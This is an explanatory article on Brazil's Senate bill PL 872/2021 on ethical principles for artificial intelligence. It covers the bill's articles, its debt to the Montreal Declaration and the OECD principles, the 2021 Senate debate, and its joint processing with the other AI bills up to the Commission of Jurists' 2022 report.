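# Brazil's Senate Bill PL 872/2021 on Ethical Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence

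## March 2021: what the bill proposed

PL 872/2021 was a bill in Brazil's Senate on the use of artificial intelligence (AI). Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, of the MDB party and the northeastern state of Paraíba, wrote it to bring ethical principles already circulating abroad into Brazilian law. The Senate published the bill, which has six articles, on 12 March 2021. The Senate never voted on it separately and shelved it on 10 December 2024, the same day it approved a different text developed from a later bill, PL 2338/2023.

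### How a bill moves through Congress

A PL (*projeto de lei*) is an ordinary bill, which Congress cites by number and year. Brazil's National Congress has two houses, the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies, and a bill must pass both. The house where it starts votes first, usually after a committee has examined it. The other house then reviews it, and if that house makes changes, the bill goes back to the first. The president then signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto. PL 2338/2023, for example, passed a special committee and then the full Senate before going to the Chamber (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024).

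The history of PL 872/2021 involves several terms of Senate procedure. The rapporteur (*relator*) is the member who reports on a bill, recommends approval or rejection, and may propose new wording. If the new wording replaces the entire bill, it is a substitute text (*substitutivo*), which formally counts as an amendment even when little of the original survives. When several bills deal with related subjects, the Senate's presidency can order joint processing (*tramitação conjunta*), in which one rapporteur's report covers all of them. If the Senate then approves one text, it can declare the other bills moot (*prejudicado*) and shelve them without a vote, because the decision on that text has settled the matter. The processing record in the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 872, de 2021* (2021) shows that PL 872/2021 was declared moot, along with six other bills.

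### The six articles

Vital do Rêgo (2021), in *Projeto de Lei N° 872, de 2021*, dealt with the scope in one sentence: the law provides for the use of AI in Brazil. That is all of Art. 1. (The heading of the printed text still has "2020" in it, so the draft was probably some months old by the time the Senate published it.)

Art. 2 has four foundations for regulating AI:

- respect for ethics, human rights, democratic values and diversity
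- protection of privacy and personal data
- transparency, reliability and security of systems
- a guarantee of human intervention "whenever necessary"

Art. 3 adds three objectives for regulation to promote: inclusive growth and sustainable development; research, innovation and entrepreneurship; and better, more efficient services for the population. Neither article directly puts a duty on anyone. Lists like these mostly help judges and officials interpret the rest of a law.

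The duties are in Art. 4, the only article that sets requirements for AI itself. AI "solutions" must:

- I: respect people's autonomy
- II: be compatible with a diverse society and culture, and not limit people's choice of lifestyle
- III: preserve solidarity between peoples and between generations
- IV: be open to democratic scrutiny, and let the population debate and control them
- V: contain safety tools that allow human intervention
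- VI: provide decisions that are traceable and free of discriminatory or prejudiced bias
- VII: follow governance standards that ensure continuous management and mitigation of the technology's potential risks

The English translations of item V differ. The Senado Federal's own translation, *Bill of Law 872/2021* (2021), has "human oversight". Vital do Rêgo's *Bill of Law No. 872 of 2021* (2021), a second translation on the website of the digital-rights group Derechos Digitales, has "human intervention", which is closer to the Portuguese *intervenção humana*. The two terms differ in meaning because a person can oversee a system without being able to intervene in it.

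The grammatical subject of all seven items is the "solution". Art. 4 does not mention the companies that develop, sell or use a system, so it is unclear which of them must ensure that the solution complies.

Art. 5 sets seven public policy guidelines for the federal government, the states, the Federal District and the municipalities: promote digital education; create training policies for workers in information technology and AI; guarantee a gradual adoption of AI; encourage public and private investment in AI research in Brazil; promote cooperation between public bodies, companies and research centres; support innovation and digital start-ups, with tax incentives for companies that invest in research; and train technology professionals in AI. The last largely repeats the second. A company cannot breach Art. 5, and it would be hard to show that a government had, because the article sets no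 budget or deadline and puts no ministry in charge.

Much of the structure of Art. 5 looks like a reworking of PL 5051/2019, an earlier AI bill by Senator Styvenson Valentim. In the Senado Federal's translation, Art. 5 of Valentim's bill also sets guidelines for the same levels of government and starts with education, training policies for workers and gradual adoption. But it calls for policies for the "protection and qualification" of workers and includes a guideline in favour of proactive regulation of AI applications. Vital do Rêgo's bill keeps the qualification, drops the protection and the regulation, and adds investment, cooperation and tax incentives.

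Art. 6 brings the law into force on the day of its publication. Valentim's bill allowed 45 days.

The bill is principles-based: it states general values and aims and leaves detailed duties, supervision and penalties to other rules. It does not define AI, set risk classes, create a supervisory authority, impose penalties or assign liability for damage. When the bill came close to a vote in May 2021, the main dispute was whether a principles-based law was a sensible way to start.

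### The justification

Brazilian bills come with a written justification by their author. In this one, which is about a page long, Senator Vital do Rêgo began with economics, citing a forecast by the consultancy Accenture that AI can double annual economic growth rates by 2035. He added that AI will raise productivity by up to 40%. He also wrote that several countries already had AI strategies, and that Brazil needed a law on the use of AI because of the technology's strategic importance.

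The figures come from a September 2016 Accenture press release, *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate*. The growth forecast was for 12 developed economies, and the 40% was an upper limit for the gain in labour productivity. Accenture's *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth* lists the countries as the United States, Japan and ten European countries. The bill's justification does not mention that the figures were more than four years old, excluded Brazil, or came from a firm with an interest in selling AI projects.

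Growth forecasts also support only part of the bill. They are a reason to promote AI, which Arts. 3 and 5 address, but a weak reason to require traceable decisions or solidarity between generations. Vital do Rêgo gave no example of harm that an AI system had caused or might cause, whereas Valentim's justification for PL 5051/2019 at least referred to risks and to mistakes by automated systems.

The argument for Art. 4 rests on a single sentence about the bill's aim, which was to "internalize" in Brazil's legal system the ethical frameworks and guidelines behind the use of AI worldwide, above all the Montreal Declaration and the recommendations of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The requirements were meant to take their authority from these two documents, so it is worth checking how much of them the senator used.

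### What came from Montreal and from the OECD

The Montreal Declaration is a set of ethical guidelines for developing AI. Université de Montréal launched it in December 2018 with Quebec's public research fund, after more than a year of consultations with citizens, experts and industry, according to Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The declaration has no legal force, but turning it into law was consistent with its aims. The robotics website Robohub, in *The Montréal Declaration*, describes the goal as a set of principles on which new rules and laws could be based. The Portuguese edition, Université de Montréal's *Declaração de Montreal pela IA Responsável* (2023), is addressed to elected and appointed political leaders as well as to companies and citizens.

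The other document is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2019. Brazil does not belong to the OECD, but AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) listed it among the six non-members that signed up straight away. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment and does not bind in law. On this side, then, the bill would have given statutory form to something Brazil had already accepted. (The OECD revised its principles in May 2024, too late to matter for a bill from 2021.)

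The first four items of Art. 4 are nearly copied from Université de Montréal's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*. The declaration has ten principles, each with a headline sentence followed by a list of more concrete demands. Vital do Rêgo used the headlines of four principles and omitted nearly all of the lists.

| Headline in the Université de Montréal text | Art. 4 of the bill | Change |
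|---|---|---|
| Respect people's autonomy, and aim to increase their control over their lives and environment | I: respect people's autonomy | The aim of more control is missing |
| Be compatible with social and cultural diversity; do not restrict lifestyle choices or personal experiences | II: the same, for lifestyle choices | "Personal experiences" is missing |
| Be compatible with maintaining bonds of solidarity among people and generations | III: preserve the bonds of solidarity among peoples and different generations | "People" has become "peoples" (*povos*), and "be compatible with" has become "preserve" |
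| Be intelligible, justifiable and accessible; be subject to democratic scrutiny, debate and control | IV: be open to democratic scrutiny, and allow debate and control by the population | Intelligible, justifiable and accessible are missing |

The change to the solidarity principle makes it grander and harder to apply. In the original, the items under the headline cover matters such as a patient's relationships with family and health care staff, or not using AI to replace people in work that depends on human relationships. The bill drops those items and changes "people" to "peoples", which makes it difficult to say how a spam filter or a credit score would comply.

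The cut to the democratic principle matters more in practice, because that principle contains most of what a person could use to challenge a particular decision. The bill includes none of the following provisions from the Declaration. People should know when an AI system has made a decision that affects them. If the decision affects their life, quality of life or reputation, they should get a justification that gives the most important factors in language they understand. Public authorities must have access to the code to check it, and whoever discovers errors must report them.

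The bill kept the Declaration's concern with bias but changed its form. The Declaration calls for AI to be designed and trained so that it does not create or reproduce discrimination, while item VI of Art. 4 covers the system's final decisions. The bill's standard is arguably stricter, since careful design would not excuse a biased result, but a breach is also harder to detect from outside.

The bill omits the principle of responsibility. Under that principle, only humans can be responsible for decisions that stem from an AI system's recommendations, and a human should make the final decision on matters that affect someone's life, quality of life or reputation, where time and circumstances permit. Vital do Rêgo's bill instead provides for tools that allow a human to intervene. It also omits the environmental principle, which covers the energy use of data centres and electronic waste. Art.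 3 does mention "sustainable development", but alongside "inclusive growth", a pairing that comes from the OECD.

Arts. 2 and 3 draw more on the OECD generally. Digital Watch's *OECD Council adopts AI recommendations* summarises the OECD's position as being that AI should promote inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, and that its design should respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and diversity. The bill repeats both lists but omits well-being from the first and replaces the rule of law with "ethics" in the second. It also includes transparency and security. The OECD calls for transparency so that people can understand an AI system's outcomes and challenge them if needed, whereas the bill lists it as a foundation in Art. 2 without specifying anything that follows from it.

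Art. 5 also overlaps with the OECD's advice to governments. AGORA's *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)* summarises the newer version of that advice as investment in research, inclusive digital ecosystems, adaptable policy frameworks, skills and preparation for changes in the labour market, and international cooperation. The bill covers research funding and skills. The cooperation in Art. 5 is between public bodies, companies and research centres, with no mention of other countries.

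### A rejected job applicant

Suppose PL 872/2021 had become law. A company in São Paulo uses software to score job applications, and the software rejects an applicant who lives in a poor district on the edge of the city. She suspects that it lowers scores for certain postcodes, which often correlate with race and income.

Item VI of Art. 4 fits her case best. If the software uses her district as a stand-in for race, its decisions have a discriminatory bias and it breaches the law. Its decisions must also be traceable, so it should be possible to reconstruct which factors produced her score. But the bill gives her no right to see that reconstruction. It doesn't even require the company to tell her that software scored her, so she may never suspect it.

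Under item V, a recruiter must be able to step in and put her back on the list. But it is unclear whether a recruiter ever has to look at her application, because Art. 2 guarantees human intervention "whenever necessary" and no article specifies who decides when it is necessary. Item VII requires the software to follow governance standards for managing risks such as this one, but the bill neither contains nor refers to any such standards. Item IV makes the software subject to control by "the population", which includes her, but provides no procedure she could use.

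The bill sets no consequences for a breach. Even if a person proves that a company's software is biased, the bill provides no authority to take her complaint, no fine for the company and no rule on compensation. The guidelines for the state in Art. 5 cover education, investment and training, but they give no official the power to demand the software's records or order the company to stop using it.

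She would have to rely on other laws. Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018 already lets a person request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, including those that profile someone professionally. Brazilian law separately forbids discrimination in hiring. A judge could treat Art. 4 as a standard for what the software should have done, which is probably the most help the bill could have given her.

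Even then the company would have two easy replies. It could say that its software isn't AI. PL 872/2021 doesn't settle whether a program counts as AI if it only filters applications by rules that a programmer fixed in advance. PL 21/2020, a bill that the Chamber of Deputies later sent to the Senate, does. In the Senado Federal's translation, it defines an AI system and excludes automation that only follows predefined parameters. The company could also blame the firm that made the software, since Art. 4 of PL 872/2021 puts the duty on the "solution" and on no one in particular. Valentim's PL 5051/2019 would have dealt with this bluntly, by making the system's human supervisor liable for the damage.

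On paper, the Declaration that the senator wanted to bring into Brazilian law would have served the applicant better. Losing a job because of a score plainly affects a person's quality of life, so she would have known that an AI system was involved, a person would normally have made the final decision, and she would have received the main reasons for it in words she could understand.

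## May to July 2021: the withdrawn vote and the Senate debate

According to its processing record, nothing happened to Vital do Rêgo's bill, PL 872/2021, for about ten weeks after the Senate published it. Then, on 25 May 2021, the Senate's presidency sent it straight to the floor, scheduled it for the next day and appointed Senator Eduardo Gomes (MDB, Tocantins) as rapporteur.

The bill skipped the committees because of the pandemic. The transcript of that day's sitting, the Senado Federal's *54ª Sessão Deliberativa Remota* (2021), records the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, citing the 2020 act that had set up remote deliberation. The presidency used the same act to send the bill to the floor. The Senate's subject committees had stopped meeting and would not start to return until August, so no committee had heard experts on the text. Gomes had about a day to write a report on it.

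Senators had until 2 p.m. on 26 May to propose amendments, and eight of them filed 17. The Senate took the bill off the agenda the same day, and the vote never took place. Gomes and 22 other senators asked instead for a thematic debate, a sitting where invited experts speak and nobody votes. The Senate approved the request on 27 May. The signatories ranged from the left-wing Workers' Party to Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of then-President Jair Bolsonaro, so the request does not appear to have divided government and opposition.

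### The 17 amendments

Senator Eduardo Girão, who chaired the debate on 16 July, gave the amendments as the reason for holding it. In the Senado Federal's *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2021), the transcript of the debate, he told the guests that the amendments considerably widened the bill's scope. The subjects of six can be matched to their authors, from the titles in the processing record and from what one of the guests said about them:

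- jobs: No. 15, by Rogério Carvalho, to extend the policies on work and employment
- explainability: No. 14, also by Carvalho, to change the wording on transparency
- start-ups: No. 16, again by Carvalho, to change the incentives
- risk assessment: No. 13, by Jean-Paul Prates
- human control: No. 17, by Styvenson Valentim, the author of PL 5051/2019
- pace of adoption: one of two amendments by Rose de Freitas (Nos. 11 and 12), to delete a rule on how fast AI may spread

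Girão's summary adds disinformation and hate speech, the inclusion of people with disabilities, education for young people and adults, investment, the role of public bodies, civil liability for a system's decisions, and a more precise definition of AI. Senator Weverton filed six of the 17.

Some of these subjects, such as liability and the definition of AI, were clear gaps in the bill. Others would have widened its scope. A rule against disinformation, for example, would have extended the bill to social media, which it didn't mention. Gomes could hardly have given a considered opinion on all these subjects in an afternoon.

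### Who was invited

The debate took place remotely on a Friday and lasted about four hours. Twelve guests had five minutes each. Four came from the ministries of Economy and of Science and Technology, and four from business associations in software, IT and the digital economy. The other four were the head of the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD), a member of the council that advises on data protection, the coordinator of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (who was also an adviser to the science minister), and one academic.

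The guest list included no trade union, consumer group or disability organisation, so nobody was there to argue for the amendments on jobs and inclusion. Rafael Krug, of the IT companies' federation Fenainfo, argued against protecting jobs through compulsory human involvement. He cited the United Kingdom, where he said automation had moved jobs rather than destroyed them. None of the guests took up disability or disinformation.

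Senator Vital do Rêgo did not speak, and Gomes took part only through questions that Girão read out, so no one in the room was responsible for defending the bill's wording.

### Which systems, and whose duties?

Jackline Conca, an undersecretary for innovation at the Ministry of Economy, gave the most careful reading of the text. She called the bill worthwhile and then went through its problems, starting with Art. 1. In her view, a law on the use of AI "in Brazil" could create legal uncertainty, because many of the products Brazilians use are developed or hosted in other countries.

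This seems fixable. The natural reading of Vital do Rêgo's Art. 1 is that it covers foreign systems used in Brazil. The General Data Protection Law already has a similar rule for foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Brazil, and PL 872/2021 could have borrowed it in a sentence. The rule would still be hard to enforce abroad, as is true of most internet law.

Conca's second objection was that the bill drew no distinction between citizens, public bodies and private companies that use AI, so it might impose duties that some of them could not meet. She asked whether it made sense to demand democratic scrutiny of an algorithm that controls sensors in a factory, and how citizens could have duties concerning a system they don't know they are using.

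The factory example is a valid criticism of the text as written, since item IV of Art. 4 opens every AI solution to scrutiny and control by the population. The citizen example is weaker, because Art. 4 puts its requirements on the "solution", and a court would probably hold the developer or the company responsible before the person using an app at home. Still, the bill could have removed this uncertainty by naming the responsible parties. Dora Kaufman, who teaches at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP) and researches AI's social effects, made much the same complaint. She said that developers and users have different rights and duties, and that the bill deals properly with neither.

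Conca also listed phrases whose meaning she found unclear: "gradual adoption", "lifestyle choices", "traceable decisions" and "people's autonomy". The last three are in Art. 4, where vagueness can hurt companies because they would have to comply without knowing what compliance means. "Gradual adoption" is in Art. 5, among the guidelines for governments. Loren Spíndola, who led the AI working group of the software companies' association Abes, warned that a general rule of gradual adoption would slow technology that was already mature and reliable, but the guideline would not have required any company to slow down. A cautious city government might still have used it as a reason to wait.

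The guests disagreed about how much a definition of AI would help. Luis Felipe Monteiro, the federal secretary for digital government, offered the OECD's definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Spíndola thought the Senate should first decide what it wanted to regulate and then choose a definition to suit. Marcio Migon, of the Internet Steering Committee, used an aircraft's autopilot to show why the definition matters. An autopilot makes decisions in place of a human, but he considered it deterministic and therefore not AI. PL 872/2021 did not settle whether such a system counted as AI.

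### The spam filter and the pacemaker

In her best-known examples about human supervision, Spíndola imagined an email filter that needed a person to confirm each piece of spam before moving it, and a pacemaker that had to wait for a doctor to check the patient's heartbeat before acting. She said that supervising every application this way would stall innovation and could cost lives.

She was right about that, but the bill doesn't require it. Art. 2 guarantees human intervention "whenever necessary", and Art. 4 calls for safety tools that allow it. Spam filters and pacemakers can work without prior human approval and still have such tools, since a user can retrieve a message from the spam folder and a cardiologist has equipment to reprogram a pacemaker.

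Her examples fit Valentim's Amendment 17 better, at least as Krug described it. He told the senators that if they approved it, cities would need a traffic officer at every set of lights to check the AI, farmers would have to fly along with their drones, and driverless cars would be impossible. Krug was an opponent and may have exaggerated. But his description is consistent with Valentim's earlier bill, which made a system's human supervisor liable for damage and so assumed the system would have one.

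A narrower version of the objection does apply to PL 872/2021. Krug also opposed any policy that "always" permits human interaction, and item V of Art. 4 requires every solution to contain the tools, without exception. Some systems act too fast for a person to intervene usefully, and an attacker could also exploit an override in a medical implant. Repeating the "whenever necessary" of Art. 2 in item V would have addressed most of these problems.

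### Can decisions be free of bias?

Kaufman's main technical objection was to item VI of Art. 4, which requires decisions free of discriminatory or prejudiced bias. She explained that most current AI systems are statistical models that learn from examples. Bias can enter through the developer's choices or the data, since data about people reflect how a society already behaves. Developers could reduce bias with the techniques available in 2021, but could not eliminate it.

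If she is right, nearly every system that makes decisions about people would break the law under a literal reading of item VI, and courts would have to decide how much bias to tolerate with no guidance from the text. The aim could still be sound. A statistical skew is not always discrimination in the legal sense, and an employer cannot normally excuse a discriminatory result by pointing out that perfect fairness is difficult. The problem is mostly the drafting, and the bill already had better wording in item VII, which refers to the continuous management and "mitigation" of risks.

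That item also partly addresses another of Kaufman's points, that models change as new data come in, so a system that complies at launch may not comply later. Such a system needs continuous management. Her complaint that nobody can translate a principle like autonomy into mathematical terms is harder to address, but it applies to many legal standards, and engineers don't need a formula for autonomy to let a user refuse an automated decision.

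Igor Luna Louro, of the digital economy chamber camara-e.net, agreed that bias needs to be mitigated. He gave the example of speech recognition, which developers first tuned to the English of American adults. It failed with teenagers' slang and British accents, but improved through use. He argued that if governments had required approval in advance, this generation would not have the technology. That may well be true, but the argument did not apply to PL 872/2021, which had no approval procedure.

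### Risk, and who would enforce the law

The government, the regulators, the academic and much of the industry agreed that duties should depend on risk, whereas Art. 4 applies the same seven requirements to every AI system. Conca contrasted software that predicts when a factory machine will need maintenance with facial recognition used by the police. Kaufman contrasted a film recommendation on Netflix with the recommendation of a medical procedure. Migon wanted the aviation industry's approach, which assesses the impact and probability of a failure for each application individually.

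Waldemar Ortunho, the head of the ANPD, linked risk to harm to fundamental rights, and mentioned hiring and the recognition of crime suspects. In the Senado Federal transcript, he asks for both technology-neutral principles, so that the law doesn't become obsolete, and duties in proportion to the possible harm. On this view, PL 872/2021 could have kept its principles, but it lacked a way to sort applications by risk and attach duties to each group.

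Kaufman also pointed out that the bill sets no fines and doesn't say which body would inspect AI systems, or whether there would be one central body or several by sector. This objection is the hardest to rebut from the bill's text, because even strict requirements in Art. 4 would have little effect if nobody checked compliance.

The guests disagreed, however, about who should do the checking. Ortunho wanted a regulator or supervisor, since no law can settle every detail in advance. Fabricio da Mota Alves, who represented the Senate on the data protection council, thought the task might fall to the ANPD. Spíndola disagreed, because AI also uses weather, farming and industrial data that have nothing to do with privacy, and she warned against copying the European idea of a dedicated agency. Luna Louro preferred the existing sector regulators, such as the civil aviation agency for aircraft and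 the health agencies for medicine. These regulators know their fields, but it is unclear which of them would handle a hiring tool.

Sergio Paulo Gallindo, president of the technology industry association Brasscom, saw less need for any of this. He said companies were already correcting their algorithms because they value ethics, and the Civil Code already allows victims to claim damages. Accepting the first argument requires a lot of trust in an industry's account of itself. The second is better, but people can only sue over a biased decision if they find out about it, and the bill didn't help with that either. Gallindo did want the law to restrict one user of AI, the state. When a member of the public asked how to prevent continuous surveillance, he said a future law should limit government use, which PL 872/2021 did not do.

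Transparency raised a related conflict with trade secrecy. Conca and Luna Louro both wanted trade secrets protected because they expected companies to invest less otherwise. Luna Louro wanted sector regulators to balance transparency and secrecy case by case. The bill mentions transparency and traceability but not trade secrets. A decision can be traceable without being public, so a company could in principle open its records only to an inspector, but this again requires that there be an inspector.

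### Too early for a law?

Several guests doubted that Brazil should legislate yet. Krug said Brazil would be the only country with such broad regulation. Luna Louro compared legislating now to regulating the internet in the 1970s; Brazil did not pass its main internet law, the Marco Civil, until 2014. In response to a question from Gomes about the risks AI posed to citizens, Monteiro said the greatest risk was blocking its development, which addressed the economy but not the risks to citizens.

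Kaufman based her case for patience on the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, the only comparable one she knew of, rather than on opposition to regulation. The proposal had taken three years to prepare and ran to 108 pages, yet critics still found it vague. She expected another three or four years of discussion, which proved about right, since the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Senate's bill had four pages and the Chamber's, PL 21/2020, had seven. Page counts are a crude measure, but the difference gives some idea of how many decisions the Brazilian texts left out. When a member of the public asked which Brazilian bill was better, Kaufman said they had the same faults.

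Gomes also asked whether an AI law made sense when the data protection law had been in force for less than a year. Migon said it did not. Penalties under the data protection law would only start in August 2021, and he wanted to see that law working first.

Unlike those in government who wanted to hold back, Henrique Miguel, of the Ministry of Science and Technology, said that regulation was necessary and had to go further than data protection. He considered a legal framework one of the essential actions among the 73 listed in the national AI strategy, which his ministry had published in April. The ministry would revise the strategy once Congress had settled the law.

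Mota Alves came closest to defending PL 872/2021. He congratulated Vital do Rêgo and Valentim on starting their Senate bills with general principles. There was no international consensus on how to regulate AI, and he thought a complete system might not have found support in the Senate at that stage. But he added that a law meant to regulate AI would also need accountability for those who develop and use it, records that an inspector could check, and penalties. He ended by asking for a complete system, "not just" one of principles.

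His defence justifies introducing the bill, but not passing it. A short, general text is useful for consulting twelve experts, who can say what is missing. It is less suitable as a law that takes effect on the day of its publication, as Art. 6 provided. If the Senate had approved the bill on 26 May, the text would have gone to the Chamber with the same gaps. None of the twelve guests asked the Senate to pass the text as it stood.

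The senators present drew the same conclusion. Esperidião Amin wanted any eventual law to include a periodic review. Izalci Lucas, who as a deputy had spent almost two terms on the Marco Civil, said the bill should not be approved that year, and perhaps not the next. Girão had suggested earlier in the debate that the Senate might decide in the second half of 2021, but after Kaufman called this hasty, he apologised and said that many more debates would be needed. Spíndola suggested that Gomes write a substitute text with broad public participation.

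In October 2021 Senator Rodrigo Cunha asked the Senate to send the bill, which had skipped committee examination in May, to its science and technology committee. His request then awaited a separate vote.

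## 2022 to August 2023: joined with the other AI bills

On 25 May 2021, the day the Senate's presidency scheduled PL 872/2021 for a vote, Senator Styvenson Valentim asked for the bill to be processed jointly with his own PL 5051/2019, which covered the same subject. The presidency took more than eight months to answer. Meanwhile, the Chamber of Deputies passed a third AI bill, PL 21/2020, on 29 September 2021, and in November a parliamentary group for entrepreneurship wrote to the Senate asking it to take up and approve that bill.

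On 3 February 2022 the presidency joined all three bills, according to the processing record of Vital do Rêgo's bill. The presidency cited Valentim's request, which covered only the two Senate bills. The Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020) shows that the Senate formally received the Chamber's bill, PL 21/2020, the same day, so that bill never went through the Senate separately.

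Joining the bills hurt PL 872/2021's chances. In May 2021, senators would have voted on Vital do Rêgo's own text. Now a single report would cover all three bills, and his wording would survive only if the rapporteur preferred it to the other two or included it in a substitute text.

### The competing bills

*Parecer sobre a Normatização de Inteligência Artificial (IA) no Brasil* (De Conti, 2022), an opinion written for the Senate, reproduced the three bills in full.

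Valentim's PL 5051/2019 has seven articles and is also principles-based. It describes AI as a technology developed to serve people and improve human well-being, and it aims to reconcile the value of human work with economic development. Its list of foundations is close to Vital do Rêgo's but includes the possibility of auditing systems, which PL 872/2021 lacks.

The bill's main rule, Art. 4, requires AI systems that make decisions to always be "auxiliary" to human decision-making, with human supervision suited to the type, seriousness and implications of the decision. This flexibility makes the traffic-light objection from the July 2021 debate look exaggerated, since one operator could presumably oversee a whole city's lights. The rule is harder to apply to driverless cars, because a car that brakes by itself is not assisting a human decision.

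Valentim also wrote PL 5691/2019, which would create a National AI Policy. The bill aims to encourage a favourable environment for developing AI technologies, according to the official summary in the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 5691, de 2019* (2019). It was in committee in February 2022, with Senator Rogério Carvalho as rapporteur, and the presidency left it out of the first group of joined bills.

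PL 21/2020 is longer, with ten articles. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck wrote the original and Deputy Luísa Canziani reworked it. The bill contains much of what the business associations had asked the Senate for in July 2021: a definition of AI, protection for trade secrets, a preference for sector regulators, and intervention proportionate to concrete risks. It says the state should write AI-specific rules only when "absolutely necessary" to ensure compliance with existing law. It also encourages self-regulation and allows developers to train systems on copyrighted material as long as this does not affect the normal exploitation of the work.

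| | PL 5051/2019 | PL 872/2021 | PL 21/2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | None | None | Systems that can learn to perceive, interpret and interact with their environment; excludes automation that only follows preset parameters |
| Human oversight | AI only assists human decisions; supervision varies with the decision | Intervention "whenever necessary"; every system must have tools that allow it | No general requirement |
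| Liability for damage | The system's human supervisor | No rule | Based on fault by default; without fault towards consumers; separate rule for public services |
| Supervisory authority | None | None | No central body; federal sector bodies monitor risks |
| Penalties | None | None | None |
| Duties of the state | Education, protection and training of workers, gradual adoption, proactive regulation | Digital education, training, gradual adoption, research, cooperation, tax incentives | Trust in AI, research, adoption, training, regulatory experiments, international cooperation |

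PL 21/2020 would have given a rejected job applicant stronger rights to information than PL 872/2021, but probably weaker protection against unintended discrimination. She would have had the right to know who operated the scoring software and, where there was a relevant risk to fundamental rights, the general criteria behind it, though trade secrets could limit the answer. However, the bill treats non-discrimination as reducing the possibility of using AI for discriminatory *purposes* and only recommends that developers look for bias, so a company that never meant to discriminate could probably satisfy it. Art. 4, VI of PL 872/2021 covers the decision itself, whatever the company intended.

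### The Commission of Jurists

On 17 February 2022, two weeks after the bills were joined, Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco created the Commission of Jurists (CJSUBIA) to help prepare a substitute text for PL 5051/2019, PL 21/2020 and PL 872/2021. This mandate more or less implied that the Senate should not pass any of the three bills as written.

The commission had 18 members. Its chair was Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, and its rapporteur was Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília. Fabricio da Mota Alves, who had come closest to defending PL 872/2021 in the July debate, was also a member.

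The commission consulted far more widely than the Senate had in 2021. The Senado Federal's (2022) file on the commission lists four days of public hearings in April and May 2022, with three panels a day, and a two-day international seminar in June. The hearings included more than 50 experts by Mendes's later count, compared with 12 guests in July 2021. The commission also received over 100 written contributions.

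In May the commission split into five working groups on concepts and principles, rights and governance, risk classification, innovation, and supervision. The groups then wrote chapters of the draft.

### What the written opinions said about PL 872/2021

At PUCRS, a Catholic university in Rio Grande do Sul, the local chapter of the AI Robotics Ethics Society (AIRES) and members of the law school wrote a detailed comparison of the bills. Sarlet, Corrêa and Oliveira (2022) sent it to the commission on 10 June under the title *Contribuições escritas a respeito dos Projetos de Lei*.

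The note used PL 21/2020 as the base for a future law and assessed which parts of the two Senate bills were worth adding. Its proposed text copied, among other things, PL 872/2021's guarantee of human intervention "whenever necessary" word for word. It also said the final law should include the practical rules in Art. 4, because the Chamber's bill had nothing similar. This assessment was more favourable than most comments on Vital do Rêgo's bill in the Senate in 2021, but some of the praise was for text that wasn't in the bill. The note presented several of the 17 amendments of May 2021 as the bill's "current wording", although the Senate never voted on them. For example, it credited PL 872/2021 with being the only bill that prohibited certain uses of AI, but the prohibitions came from an amendment by Senator Weverton against fake news and messages that promote intolerance or violence.

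The note's criticisms are more convincing. Sarlet and colleagues argued that all three bills open by referring to the use or application of AI (PL 21/2020 also mentions development), but harm can originate in collecting data, training, testing or monitoring. They therefore wanted the law to cover a system's whole life cycle. This criticism applies particularly to PL 872/2021, since Art. 1 mentions only use. Item VII of Art. 4 does require continuous risk management, but a developer could argue that this duty starts only when someone uses the system.

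The note rejected both definitions of AI before the Senate. Another of Weverton's amendments to PL 872/2021 would have defined AI as technology able to simulate human faculties linked to intelligence or perception of the environment. The note objected that this explains one disputed concept with another. The definition in PL 21/2020 excluded too much. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used logic and search and did not learn in the sense the bill required. Some autonomous weapons also follow preset rules. The note had good reason to recommend deleting the exclusion, because the law should not leave out weapons just because their programming is old-fashioned.

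It also questioned the idea behind Vital do Rêgo's bill. The bills drew on the OECD's principles, but it argued that Brazil's needs differ greatly from those of the countries leading in AI, so Brazil should assess the ethics of the technology in its own social and cultural conditions. The group had mapped more than 200 sets of ethical guidelines from around the world, so it was not objecting to foreign sources as such. Its other proposals included a dedicated agency, a ban on social scoring, and two years for companies to adapt, whereas PL 872/2021 would have given them no time.

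Rafael De Conti, a lawyer, sent a harsher opinion at the end of June. He thought an ordinary law should not repeat principles already in the Constitution or other laws, because repetition makes them commonplace and easy to ignore. He added that Art. 2 even repeats itself, since human rights already include the protection of personal data. He suggested reading Art. 4 "in reverse", as a list of what was already going wrong: algorithms that people don't know about guide their choices, online bubbles work against diversity, and companies own the code that the population is supposed to control. He thought these problems would be less serious if people obeyed the existing rules, so he saw little use in restating those rules.

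This argument is strong against Arts. 2 and 3, which consist almost entirely of general values. It is weaker against the requirements for traceable decisions and tools for intervention, which are specific to automated systems and would be hard for a judge to derive from the Constitution alone.

De Conti did like one phrase in the bill, "whenever necessary", because it leaves room for AI to work without needless human involvement. The PUCRS group copied the same phrase. He doubted that human intervention makes a system safe, since the person who intervenes may be the one who wants to cause harm. That is a fair warning against treating oversight as a cure-all, but it barely addresses cases where a person corrects a machine's obvious error.

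His own solution was far more radical than anything in the bills. Each AI would become a legal person, like a company, with registered purposes and its own capital to pay for damage. A fifth of its after-tax earnings would go to a public basic-income fund, rising to half after 14 years. After operating for ten years, it would be free to reprogram itself. With the registration and the capital, a victim would at least have known whom to sue, which PL 872/2021 did not specify.

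### From principles to rights and risk classes

The commission approved its final report on 1 December 2022 and handed it to Pacheco five days later. On 8 December the Senate attached the report, more than 900 pages with its annexes, to the three bills.

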